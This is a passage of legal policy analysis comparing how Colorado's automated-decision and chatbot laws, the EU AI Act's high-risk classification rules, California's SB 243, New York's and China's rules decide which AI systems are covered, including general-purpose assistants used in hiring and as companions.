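The employer has the same duties in both cases but gets no help with the email assistant. Under the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, a deployer breaks the law if it cannot explain how the software influenced a decision or accurately give the main reasons for the outcome. The manager's firm would have to do this for a model that neither supplier has any duty to document. A sensible firm would ban the use of the assistant in hiring and buy a product that comes with documentation. Legislators might welcome this, but it depends on the firm knowing what its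 managers ask the assistant.

The "actual knowledge" rule also gives suppliers a reason not to ask questions. CCIA wanted the state to list facts that do not amount to actual knowledge, including a model's technical ability to help with consequential decisions, inquiries from customers, and published examples that happen to touch on covered domains. Technical ability should not count, because every capable general-purpose model can compare job applicants. One vague inquiry proves little, but a supplier that has answered 200 recruiters' questions about scoring résumés knows what its customers are doing. CCIA accepted that configuration guidance and templates for such decisions are relevant to whether a component is covered, but a template for comparing résumés may be hard to distinguish from a published example of the same thing.

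Under the draft rules, "midstream developers" are companies that build covered ADMT into their own covered product and supply it to others. They must reasonably obtain the documentation for each component and pass it on, which is meant to get information from the model's maker to the employer. The draft's example is a company that builds an application on other companies' large language models and sells it to customers, who add their own data. The Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) says the aim is to make information flow between the parties and ensure that each understands its duties.

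The draft had some technical faults. Its definition applies only if the component is itself covered ADMT, which a general-purpose model usually is not until someone uses it in a decision. But the example refers to "any ADMT", not just covered ADMT. The rule cites the act's section on deployers' notices, although the duty to write documentation is in the section on developers.

These faults are easy to correct, but the rule is more fundamentally limited because it requires a company to pass documents on, and the maker of a general-purpose model may have no duty to write any. The gap is only partial for the hiring app, because its seller must still document the app, including the limitations the seller knows about. The seller could test how the whole app treats different groups of applicants without knowing how the model was trained. The rule does nothing in the email case, because nobody sells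 the assistant as a hiring product.

The department also asked in its notice who should be responsible when a staffing agency runs the software and an employer relies on the result. The act does not expressly address deployers that rely on software someone else operates. Unless the rules settle this, an applicant might get no explanation because the agency and the employer each expect the other to send it.

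### A presumption for general-purpose assistants

Both industry groups wanted a simpler solution to these problems. CCIA proposed a presumption that general-purpose AI tools do not trigger the act when a human "retains full decision authority", even if that person refers to the output when deciding. The Chamber made nearly the same request for general-purpose tools that summarize, translate, draft or organize information.

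The best argument from industry groups is that a company with 500 employees who use an assistant all day cannot know which of their questions concern a job applicant, so it might post a notice about everything or ban the assistant. CCIA adds that if routine matters such as shift assignments also trigger notices, companies will have less time for people whom a decision has seriously harmed. The Chamber expects compliance to be hardest for small businesses and expects some of them to abandon AI tools.

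The consumer groups EPIC, CFA and Fairplay took the opposite position in comments filed the same day. They agreed that using ChatGPT or a summarizing tool in a decision should not automatically bring someone under the act, but argued that the act should apply if someone uses ChatGPT to generate a score or prediction for the decision. They asked the state to clarify that a system is not excluded merely because it doesn't typically produce scores.

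The consumer groups have the better argument about rankings and scores. CCIA's own example of clear material influence is software that ranks job applicants when the employer interviews only those at the top. A general-purpose assistant can produce the same ranking, and its other uses don't change the effect on the applicants at the bottom. Leaving the final choice to a person doesn't remove the problem either, since the résumé screeners in the University of Washington experiment could choose anyone and still mostly followed a biased AI.

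CCIA also suggested asking whether the outcome would stay the same in the "substantial majority of cases" without the software. In the earlier example of 700 recommended rejections, the employer rejected 690 people and would have rejected 650 of them anyway. The test would therefore point towards exempting the employer, even for its decisions about the 40 people it rejected because of the software.

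The consumer groups' clarification mentions only scores and predictions, so it would miss the manager's assistant, which recommended one applicant and gave two reasons. The statute's stricter exclusion for summaries does treat recommendations as a reason for coverage. The clarification would also miss the care summaries, where the difference lay in the choice of words.

The August draft did not adopt the industry presumption. Its own presumption of material influence applies to general-purpose assistants as it does to other systems, unless a statutory exclusion applies. The summarizing exclusion doesn't cover the manager's question because she asked for a recommendation. Whether the act covers her firm therefore depends largely on who counts as "a person" and, if her intent doesn't count, on whether she is a "consumer" and what the vendor's policy prohibits.

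## The EU AI Act: classification by intended purpose

Under Colorado's act, an employer's duties depend largely on what its managers do with the software. The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, classifies a system by the use that its supplier, called the "provider", intends. The provider must classify the system before selling it or putting it into use. Most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, write technical documentation, run a quality management system, check the system against the Act's requirements and monitor it after sale. A deployer has lighter duties, such as telling applicants that it uses the system in decisions about them.

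A system can become high-risk in two ways. The first applies to AI that is a product already requiring an outside safety assessment under EU law, or a safety component of such a product. The second covers most decisions about people and depends on Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes a listed use, unless an exemption in Article 6(3) applies.

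### Matching a purpose to the list

The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales and promotional material, statements and technical documentation. An advertisement that shows a program ranking job applicants can therefore make the program high-risk, even if the manual never mentions hiring. Providers judge for themselves whether the intended purpose is high-risk, and the Act requires the European Commission to publish guidelines to help them. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May, more than three months late, and the Commission took comments until 23 July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

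Under the draft, human involvement does not change whether a system's purpose is on the list. A provider of résumé-ranking software therefore can't avoid the AI Act by telling customers to read every application. By contrast, an employer can often avoid California's regulations and Article 22 of the GDPR by having a competent person review the software's output.

The employment entry is also wider than its American counterparts. It covers software for recruiting or selecting people, including software that places targeted job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates. Under the European Commission's draft, recruitment begins with the search for potential applicants, whereas New York City's law does not apply when an employer searches a résumé bank for people to invite to apply. The entry also covers self-employed workers, so a delivery platform that uses software to permanently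 close a courier's account is probably using a high-risk system, although Colorado's act probably does not protect the courier.

The entry on credit is narrower. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), the draft guidelines treat mortgages and ordinary loans as essential services, but not premium credit cards or loans for leisure. A scoring tool sold only for holiday loans would apparently fall outside the list. This limit makes more sense for protecting access to necessities than for preventing discrimination.

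### The Article 6(3) exemption

Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it does not pose a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". According to the Act's preamble, this means having no impact on the substance, and therefore the outcome, of a decision. Colorado's "materially influence" test is similar, but it applies to what happened in a particular decision, whereas the EU provider applies its test in advance to the tasks it intends the system to perform.

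A provider can use the exemption if the system meets any one of four conditions:

- **It performs a narrow procedural task.** Examples are turning free text into structured data, sorting documents into fixed categories and finding duplicates. Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" goes beyond this, because the label is a judgment.
- **It improves the result of finished human work.** A program may polish a decision letter that an official has already written, but it may not propose a substantially different decision.
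- **It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them.** A school could use software to find inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. The software must not replace or influence the finished assessment without proper human review.
- **It performs a preparatory task.** Examples are indexing files and showing an official the legal provisions that apply to a benefits claim. A recommendation on the claim itself does not qualify.

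Under the draft, software that flags an incomplete form so the applicant can correct it may also count as performing a narrow procedural task. Colorado's lenders wanted to go further and let software reject the application.

Lawyers may disagree about whether meeting a condition is enough. DLA Piper treats the lack of material influence as a further requirement, whichever condition the system meets. Under the European Commission's draft, the provider must interpret the four conditions narrowly and in light of the wording on material influence, but does not assess risk separately. The two approaches will usually lead to the same result, because a task that shapes the outcome is hard to call procedural or preparatory.

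A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling, a term the Act takes from the GDPR, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it may involve no judgment or prediction. Software that checks past hiring decisions for inconsistencies profiles people if it also evaluates the recruiters who made those decisions.

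In hiring, this rule should settle most arguments about how much a system influences the decision. Software that scores applicants' suitability evaluates their likely performance at work, so it seems to be profiling them whether the score counts for 5% of the result or 50%. Reducing the score's weight therefore doesn't take the software out of the high-risk category. The drawback is that a score that almost never matters brings the same duties as one that decides who gets the job.

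A provider that uses the exemption must document its reasons before it sells the system and register it in an EU database. The high-risk duties then apply to neither the provider nor its customers. National authorities can demand the documentation, order corrections and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

### One résumé tool, three classifications

Suppose a company sells a program that reads résumés. The first version extracts each applicant's jobs, dates and qualifications and puts them in a database that recruiters can search. This use is on the Act's high-risk list, but the European Commission's draft gives almost the same program as an example of an exempt one. The draft describes the program's work as a narrow procedural task but cites the condition for preparatory tasks. The program is exempt under either condition, though the company must still document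 its assessment and register the program.

The second version compares each résumé with the job description and names the five best applicants. It is high-risk even if recruiters often override it. The company takes on the full duties of a provider, and each employer becomes a deployer.

In the third version, the company sells the comparison to job seekers, who use it to adapt their résumés to a vacancy. Under the draft, this version falls outside the list because the applicant controls it and the employer plays no part. The company does not even have to register it. The second and third versions could use the same model and calculate the same match between a résumé and a job. The different treatment is sensible because an employer can use the result to exclude someone, while a job seeker can only use it to write a better résumé.

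The boundary between the first two versions is harder to draw. The draft exempts a résumé database that recruiters can search, but treats as high-risk a tool that takes criteria such as years of experience and returns a shortlist of matching people. A recruiter who searches the database for "five years in a warehouse" also gets a list of matching people. If a routine update then adds a language model that puts the best matches first, the program ranks applicants, so it should lose its exemption and could become high-risk.

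The company can't avoid this by selling the extraction and the ranking as separate modules, because the draft treats several components as one system when together they materially influence a decision about a person. The same applies to AI agents that work through linked steps.

### When the product is for everything

A résumé tool has an obvious purpose, but vendors offer general assistants for almost any office task. If a vendor's materials present such a system as broadly applicable and do not "consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses", the European Commission's draft treats high-risk uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A ban in the terms of service does not exclude a use if the vendor's examples or marketing promote it.

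DLA Piper reads this as, in effect, a presumption that broadly marketed assistants are high-risk. It expects the standard to be hard to meet, since many vendors mention recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions in their marketing. The standard also seems stricter than Colorado's condition about acceptable use policies, because the exclusion must be consistent across all of a vendor's materials.

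Read literally, the paragraph covers far too much. If a vendor excluded nothing, its assistant would be high-risk even for a bakery that used it only to write menus. The vendor would also have to meet the Act's requirements for every listed use its product could serve, from grading exams to assessing asylum claims. Few would try, so most vendors would probably exclude the listed uses. That would make their materials more consistent, but it wouldn't stop a manager from asking the assistant about ten job applicants.

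The paragraph is also open to legal challenge because the Act distinguishes the intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", while the draft uses foreseeability to decide what a vendor intended. In its discussion of employment, the draft itself accepts that software for evaluating business tenders isn't high-risk just because it could evaluate a self-employed bidder.

A vendor could also cite *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act and bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this, and also systems for which it is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, if the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Legislators added nothing similar to the test for high-risk systems, which suggests that foreseeability alone should not be enough to make a system high-risk. The Commission could reply that a company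 advertising its assistant for "any task at work" intends people to use it in hiring. This reply is convincing for that company, but much less so for one that advertises only help with writing and never mentions decisions about people.

### Who becomes the provider

A customer can make an assistant high-risk even if the vendor has properly kept it out of that category. Article 25(1)(c) transfers the provider's duties to anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system already on the market, including a general-purpose one, in a way that makes it high-risk.

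Suppose a firm in Dublin connects a general assistant to its job applications mailbox and gives it standing instructions to grade every applicant from 1 to 10. The vendor has consistently excluded hiring from the assistant's permitted uses, so the firm has clearly changed the system's purpose and becomes the provider. Before using the system, the firm must document it, manage its risks, check that it meets the Act's requirements and register it. These duties are meant for software companies, but the firm did not build the model and may know little about it.

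Article 25(2), as rewritten by the amending law, requires the original provider to help in such cases by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing. Providers can now be fined for failing to do so. The law firm Steptoe notes that the duty doesn't apply if the original provider expressly barred customers from turning its system into a high-risk one. A vendor that excludes hiring as a use can therefore avoid both the high-risk duties and the duty to help.

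A company that sells a high-risk hiring app built on someone else's general-purpose model is better placed, because it and the model's maker must agree in writing on the information and technical help the maker will provide. This applies even if the maker releases the model under an open licence.

The outcome is much less clear if the manager asks her assistant which of ten applicants looks strongest. DLA Piper argues that the user of a multi-purpose assistant defines its intended purpose and may therefore take on the provider's duties. This argument has some appeal, because the manager chose the use and the applicants are affected just as they would be by a hiring product.

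But the Act's definition of intended purpose refers to the provider's instructions, marketing and documentation, and a question typed into a chat window is none of these. If every prohibited use changed the intended purpose, the Act would hardly need a separate concept of misuse. And if the manager's question did change the purpose, her firm would have had to assess the assistant before she typed it, because a provider's duties begin before first use. It therefore seems more likely that one question does not change the purpose. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle the point.

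The following table applies the draft guidelines and this reading of Article 25 to both cases.

| | Vendor consistently excludes hiring | Vendor offers the assistant for everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm sets up the assistant to grade applicants** | Firm is the provider, and the vendor need not help it | Vendor is the provider; firm is a deployer, unless it modifies the system substantially |
| **Manager asks one question** | Probably nobody has high-risk duties | Vendor is the provider; firm is a deployer |

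The vendor's wording thus makes a large difference to the ten applicants. The right-hand column also assumes that the vendor accepts the Commission's view. Article 25(1)(c) applies to a system "which has not been classified as high-risk", and it is unclear whether this includes an assistant that its vendor wrongly classified as not high-risk. If it does, the firm that sets the assistant up for grading could become the provider because of the vendor's mistake.

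A firm falls between the two cases if one of its recruiters writes a good prompt for comparing applicants and shares it with eleven colleagues. If the firm adds the prompt to its hiring manual, it has in effect written instructions for a new use, and treating it as the provider seems reasonable. If the colleagues just copy the prompt from one another, the effect on applicants may be the same, but it is harder to say that the firm changed anything.

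### Can firms classify their systems consistently?

A purpose trigger is supposed to give companies a definite answer about whether a product is regulated before they sell it. The best-known test of this is *AI Act* (2023) by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business. appliedAI classified 106 systems from a public library under the drafts of the Act then in negotiation. The systems covered ten corporate functions, such as marketing, accounting and human resources.

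Of 106 AI systems, appliedAI classified 19 as high-risk (18%) and 44 as low-risk (42%), found one that might be prohibited, and could not classify the other 42 (40%). The high-risk share was therefore between 18% and 58%, while the Commission had expected 5% to 15%. appliedAI thought companies in doubt would choose the high-risk category, although its discussions with EU institutions suggested that most of the unclear systems could be low-risk.

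In human resources, nine of the ten systems were high-risk and one was unclear, while in accounting and finance seven of ten were unclear. The list seems to have worked well for products made for hiring. Most of the confusion came from other terms, such as "critical infrastructure" and "safety component". The study is now mainly of historical interest because legislators later changed the text. It also had only one group classify the systems, so it did not test whether different firms would reach the same answer.

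Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, built a web tool that turns the final Act's rules into a series of questions, and tested it with 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. They watched 11 people use it on systems from their own work, then let 67 others use it alone while the software logged how long they spent on each question. Participants had trouble interpreting the legal definitions and the Act's scope, and clear explanations and practical examples helped significantly. This supports the Commission's decision to fill its draft with examples. But the study can't show whether people in the first group would have classified the same system the same way, because each of them classified a different one.

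Software can do part of the classification. In the *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), an automated classifier identified 88% of the high-risk scenarios, and 82% of the scenarios it labelled high-risk were in fact high-risk. Each description included the system's intended use, so the classifier didn't have to work out what a general assistant was for, which is the hardest part of the task in practice.

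The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* classified the riskiest use of each of 628 German AI startups, using a language model and manual checks. A single team's classifications can show where the burden of the Act will fall, but not whether the startups would agree with them. None of these studies tested whether several firms would classify the same general-purpose assistant in the same way, though the draft guidelines and Article 25 leave the most room for disagreement about such assistants.

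### The 2026 delay and changes to registration

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay that would affect uses such as analyzing CVs and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, which would also rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR, but legislators finished the AI part much sooner. According to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, the member states gave their final approval on 29 June 2026, and the law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

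The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The official reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. This is fair, since a provider can hardly check its product against standards that don't exist, but the delay means the EU's main rules on hiring software will start more than three years after the Act became law.

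The European Union's amending law did not change Article 6(3), including the four conditions and the profiling rule. The Commission can still change the conditions without a full legislative procedure. The Commission had proposed abolishing the registration duty for exempted systems. Legislators kept the duty but removed from the form the summary of why the provider thinks its system is exempt and the list of countries where the system is available. The public will still be able to see which condition a provider relies on, but not the provider's reasoning. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

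The law also exempts some older products from the high-risk requirements. If a company lawfully sells the first unit of a résumé-ranking program in November 2027, it can keep selling the program to new private employers in 2029 without meeting those requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Vendors of general assistants may benefit less, because they often replace the underlying model, and a regulator could treat a new model as a significant change in design.

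## Laws on chatbots offered to the public

Legislators use service triggers for chatbots because a conversation can harm a user even when the system makes no decision about them. Suppose a 15-year-old talks to a chatbot for three hours every night, stops seeing her friends and one evening tells it that she wants to die. Colorado's act on automated decisions, New York City's hiring law and Article 22 of the GDPR do not apply, because nobody has refused her a job, a loan or a school place. The EU's high-risk list doesn't include companionship either.

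US states have quickly passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve. New York's, California's and Hawaii's are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require operators to tell users they are talking to AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

The sponsors were concerned about emotional dependence and self-harm. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Javier Mabrey, a sponsor of Colorado's law, linked chatbots that act as romantic partners to dependence "and in some cases suicide". The advocacy group Healthier Colorado (2026) cites a national survey in JAMA Network Open, which found that millions of young Americans had asked generative AI for mental health advice and that more than 40% were never directed to professional help or crisis resources. The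 survey is good evidence for requiring referrals, but the case for regulating attachment rests more on individual tragedies. *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026) also cites studies in which AI companions may have reduced loneliness and anxiety.

### California's "capable of meeting a user's social needs"

The California Legislature's *CA SB243* defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that people talk to in ordinary language, that adapts its human-like responses to them and that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like ("anthropomorphic") traits and being able to keep up a relationship from one conversation to the next. The law has applied since January 1, 2026.

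An operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the operator has a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. The operator must also disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the extra duties toward users who are minors include reminding them to take a break at least every three hours and taking reasonable measures against sexually explicit images.

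The word "capable" makes the definition broad. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims points out that a chatbot's purpose does not determine whether it is a companion chatbot, unless an exemption applies. A general assistant that remembers past conversations and answers warmly can probably meet some people's social needs, even if its maker sells it for writing reports. The statute's definition does not specify what social needs are, and they might include friendship, romance, or just having someone to joke with.

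It is also unclear whether the two features after "including by" are requirements or examples. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* presents human-like features as one element of the definition, while Bass, Berry & Sims puts "or" between them and the ability to sustain a relationship. If both features are required, an operator might avoid the law by deleting the chatbot's memory after each conversation, but if they are examples, a chatbot without memory could still be a companion.

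The main exclusion covers bots "used only for" customer service, a business's operations, productivity, internal research or technical assistance. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* quotes this wording and warns that the definition is broad. "Used" could refer to what the operator offers or to what users do. The manager who asked her email assistant about ten job applicants was using it for work, which fits the exclusion. But if she spends an evening telling the same assistant about her divorce, she has used it for more than productivity. If such use ends the exclusion, hardly any general assistant can rely on it, but if only the operator's offer counts, the exclusion protects an office assistant that thousands of people confide in.

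California also exempts some smart speakers and video game characters. To be exempt, a speaker must neither sustain a relationship nor produce output likely to provoke an emotional response. A speaker that reads a child a sad bedtime story might fail this condition, even though reading the story doesn't make it a companion. The condition for games is more sensible. The character must stick to the game and be unable to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. According to a legislative analysis in the California Legislature's records, the bill lost some support after late amendments added these exemptions and replaced outside audits with self-reporting.

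### Colorado's "primarily simulates human conversation"

Colorado's HB 26-1263, now called the Chatbot Safety Act, covers conversational artificial intelligence services. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) defines such a service as an AI system that is "accessible to the general public" and "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction" through adaptive text, images or sound. Coverage does not depend on social needs or relationships. The Senate passed the bill on May 11, 2026, the House accepted the Senate's changes the next day, and Governor Polis signed it on May 29. The duties begin on January 1, 2027.

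These duties are heavier than California's. Operators must use accepted or commercially reasonable methods to estimate users' ages. For minors, they must take measures against sexual content and against statements that simulate emotional dependence. They must also provide privacy settings for minors and may not offer them points or rewards to encourage use. For all users, operators must disclose that the service is AI, follow a protocol on suicide and self-harm, and report on it to the Attorney General every year.

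Because the definition doesn't require a relationship, it covers a general assistant that someone uses as a companion, unless an exclusion applies. The word "primarily" leaves room for doubt, because a company could argue that its assistant primarily writes code, edits documents and makes images, and that conversation is only how users ask for these things. This argument is weak for a chatbot that people mostly talk to. It is stronger for an AI agent that takes one instruction and returns a finished spreadsheet an hour later, though users may also be able to chat with that agent. The definitions in the state's August draft rules do not include "primarily".

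### Colorado's exclusions

The act has twelve exclusions. Eleven appear in the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Requirements for an Operator of a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026), the text from the House's second reading in April. A Senate committee then amended two of these and added the twelfth. The table shows how some exclusions could exempt a product that raises the concerns behind the law.

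| What the exclusion covers | A product it could wrongly leave out |
|---|---|
| Tools primarily designed and marketed for developers or researchers | A free test page for a new model, advertised to programmers, where teenagers role-play because it has few filters |
| Shopping, orders and customer service | A clothing shop's "personal stylist" with a name and a memory, which a lonely customer talks to every night |
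| Tools primarily designed and marketed for business use | A writing assistant on a business plan, which a self-employed translator also treats as a confidant |
| Video game features limited to dialogue about the game | A dating game, because the romance is the game |
| Theme park features limited to dialogue about the park | A cartoon character that children keep talking to at home through the park's app |
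| Educational tools for schools that are not designed for companionship | A cheerful homework tutor that a bullied pupil turns to every evening |
| Tools used by certain health care organisations | A hospital's chatbot that keeps discharged patients company |

Most of these exclusions depend on what the operator designed the chatbot to do, even though the harm comes from how people use it. This is hard to avoid because operators need to know their duties before anyone uses the chatbot. But legislators could have avoided some of the gaps. The exclusion for games, for example, would be much safer with California's condition about mental health and sexual content.

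*Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (EPIC, Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, 2026) calls the exclusions "a compliance team's dream". It asks the state to consider removing the theme park exclusion, since theme park chatbots are likely to be made mainly for children. It also argues that companies can comply with both the chatbot law and existing health privacy laws. This seems right, because privacy laws mostly control what happens to a patient's data, not whether a chatbot encourages the patient to depend on it.

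The groups' worry about the exclusion for developers and researchers is less convincing. They note that OpenAI first described ChatGPT as a "research release" and that Google researchers developed Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. However, the exclusion depends on whom the company designs and markets a product for, not on who built it, and OpenAI does not now market ChatGPT mainly to researchers. The groups also observe that the largest chatbot companies advertise the same tools for education, business and shopping. That makes an exclusion harder to claim, since a product marketed for many uses is hard to describe as "primarily" for any one of them.

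**Narrow topics.** The bill originally excluded any service about a "narrow and discrete topic", which could have exempted a chatbot that only discusses its users' love lives. Colorado General Assembly's *House Floor Amendment* (2026) limited the exclusion to services that also "cannot" produce sexually explicit material or "maintain dialogue" about suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

The condition now causes the opposite problem. A birdwatching society might offer a chatbot that identifies birds and runs on a general-purpose model. The society can instruct it to stay on the subject, but a persistent user may still get it to talk about something else. If "cannot" means that this must be impossible, the society has to estimate its visitors' ages and file annual reports on suicide referrals. A study aid for *Romeo and Juliet* has a simpler problem, because it can't explain the ending without discussing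 suicide.

The condition may also favor the wrong response. If a user tells the bird chatbot that he wants to die, a chatbot that answers kindly and keeps talking with him while he finds a crisis line has arguably maintained a dialogue about suicide, while one that replies "I can only help with birds" has not. The exclusion would be better if it expressly allowed a referral and a supportive reply.

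**Voice devices.** The exclusion for voice or text assistants in consumer electronic devices had the same condition until the Senate committee replaced "maintain" with "encourage". A smart speaker can therefore respond to a suicidal user and keep the exclusion, provided it can't encourage the conversation. EPIC and its co-authors object that the condition depends on content and is hard to guarantee. The condition also doesn't cover emotional attachment. If a toy company can describe a talking teddy bear as an assistant for an electronic device, the bear could qualify for the exclusion by avoiding two subjects, even if it tells a four-year-old every evening that it misses her.

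Of the exclusions in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026), the twelfth matters most for embedded features. It covers a feature within another application, web interface or program if the feature "is not designed to simulate emotional companionship" or encourage emotional dependence, and "is not a conversational artificial intelligence service" or a feature of a social media platform.

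If "that" refers to the feature, the exclusion is circular, because it exempts only features that aren't conversational artificial intelligence services and so weren't covered anyway. EPIC and its co-authors appear to take "that" as referring to the surrounding software, since they describe tools integrated into applications that "are not themselves" conversational services. On this reading, the assistant in the manager's email program falls outside the law because an email program isn't a chatbot.

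The reading based on the surrounding software is better because it gives the exclusion some effect, but it also creates a gap. A fitness app is not a chatbot or a companion, so its operator could add an AI coach that will talk about anything and claim the exclusion. If the same coach were offered as a separate app, the full duties would apply. Users may well confide more in the coach inside the fitness app, which already has data on their sleep and weight. The state could limit this gap by treating the coach as a separate service if users can hold open-ended conversations with it.

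### Who counts as the general public

Colorado's definition applies only to systems that are accessible to the general public. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft includes any system that a company makes available to consumers directly through a product or service, whether it is free or paid and whether or not users have to sign up. This addresses the argument a company might make that its subscribers are members and not the public. The draft excludes "internal-only workforce" systems in restricted environments that require a login and do not face consumers.

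HB 26-1263 added its definitions to the same part of Colorado's statutes as the act on automated decisions, where "consumer" includes an employee. Without the workforce sentence, an employer that gave its staff a chat assistant might therefore have been making it available to consumers. HB 26-1263 also excludes tools that a business uses "solely for internal purposes," which would usually exclude such an assistant anyway.

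The draft covers chatbots that are accessible to the general public, regardless of how many people use them. A hobbyist's free chatbot with twelve users is covered, but a supermarket chain's assistant for its 50,000 employees is not. If a 17-year-old who works there on weekends tells the assistant that she is thinking of hurting herself, the law does not require a referral. Her employer may have other reasons to provide one, but using a staff account does not make the conversation any safer for her.

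The draft seems to treat a university's student assistant as public, even if it requires a login and is closed to outsiders, because students are not a workforce and the university offers the assistant to them directly. The assistant would be exempt if the exclusion for educational tools applied, but that exclusion covers only tools that support "specific and limited" purposes in a school setting, which a general assistant for 30,000 students probably does not do.

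The draft also defines "makes publicly available" to include offering a service to a third party through a sale or licence. The Senate committee's definition of "operator" covers anyone who develops a service and makes it publicly available, or who offers one to a consumer. If a company develops a companion character and licenses it to a dating site, both companies could be operators. The developer may see only the text of each conversation, while the dating site may know the user's date of birth. It would make sense for the site to estimate ages and for the developer to prevent harmful replies, but the definitions do not divide these tasks between them.

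These laws are less likely to cover the supplier of a bare general-purpose model than the maker of the companion character, because the model may be only a component of the dating site's chatbot and not a conversational service that the public can use. If the supplier also runs a public chatbot on the model, it is the operator of that chatbot.

### China's public-service test

China adopted a much wider public-service trigger with its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 15, 2023. The measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They do not cover companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there.

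The measures do not require a service to simulate conversation, so they cover image generators that Colorado's law would probably leave out. This fits their aim, which is largely to control what the public sees. Providers must keep out content that the state prohibits, and those whose services can influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The measures also direct providers to prevent minors from relying too much on generative AI, but they don't single out companion products.

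The measures distinguish public from internal use much as Colorado's draft does. They cover a free app open to everyone but not an assistant for a company's own engineers. They do not define "the public", so it is unclear whether they cover a service that a vendor sells only to businesses. Their definition of a provider includes those who supply generative AI through a programming interface, so a company is not exempt simply because customers reach its model through someone else's software.

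In December 2025 China's internet regulator proposed separate measures for human-like AI. The draft covers services that are open to the public, simulate human personality, thinking and communication, and interact emotionally with users. Providers would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over the conversation if a user clearly expresses an intention to commit suicide. These duties would add to the 2023 duties, which have a broader trigger and already cover general assistants. If an assistant were wrongly judged not to interact "emotionally", its users would therefore lose only the extra protections. In California, a chatbot outside SB 243's definition has no duties under that law.

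### How wide the definition should be

New York's law defines "AI companion" narrowly. In the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, the term means a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering past interactions to personalise later ones, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A general assistant that remembers a user and discusses her loneliness every night would not qualify if it never asked about her feelings unprompted. Its operator could also argue that the assistant was not designed to simulate a relationship.

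This gap could affect many people. Browning writes that therapy and companionship became the leading use of generative AI chatbots in 2025. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT messages put relationships and personal reflection at about 2% of messages. Even 2% is a very large number of conversations on a service with hundreds of millions of users. *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026), a report by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, accordingly discusses "companion-like" products as well as those made for companionship.

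Most of the twelve state laws nevertheless require human-like features and a sustained relationship, according to Tobey and colleagues. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have the broader wording about simulating human conversation. Colorado's version satisfied neither side. The Center Square's *Colorado House advances bill restricting AI chatbots* reports that Sean Camacho, another sponsor, defended it by saying that chatbots operate "under no legal duty to consider the well-being of the user". But Jon Murray's Denver Post article, *New Colorado law limits AI chatbot interactions with kids*, reports that some advocates of tight regulation thought the final bill did not go far enough. The title of an article by two lawyers, Fox and Shah (2026), *Colorado's New Chatbot Law May Be Defined By Its Carveouts*, suggests that disputes will be over the law's exemptions.

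The industry's best argument is that a broad definition imposes costs on services that do not pose the risk the law is meant to address. Crowell & Moring contrasts the breadth of California's definition with the sponsors' stated aim of protecting children from the effects of ongoing social contact with AI companions. A company that wrongly concludes that a law does not cover it can also face large penalties. The House text of Colorado's bill set a penalty of $5,000 and counted each unlawful output as a separate violation, so forty unlawful outputs could have cost an operator $200,000.

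Broad coverage also burdens users, because every operator in Colorado has to estimate ages. EPIC and its co-authors want few exclusions, but they also warn that age checks could add to commercial surveillance. These positions conflict to some extent, because if the law covers the birdwatching society's chatbot, adults may have to give up personal information to ask it about birds. The groups would require methods that collect as little information as possible, which would reduce the burden but not remove it.

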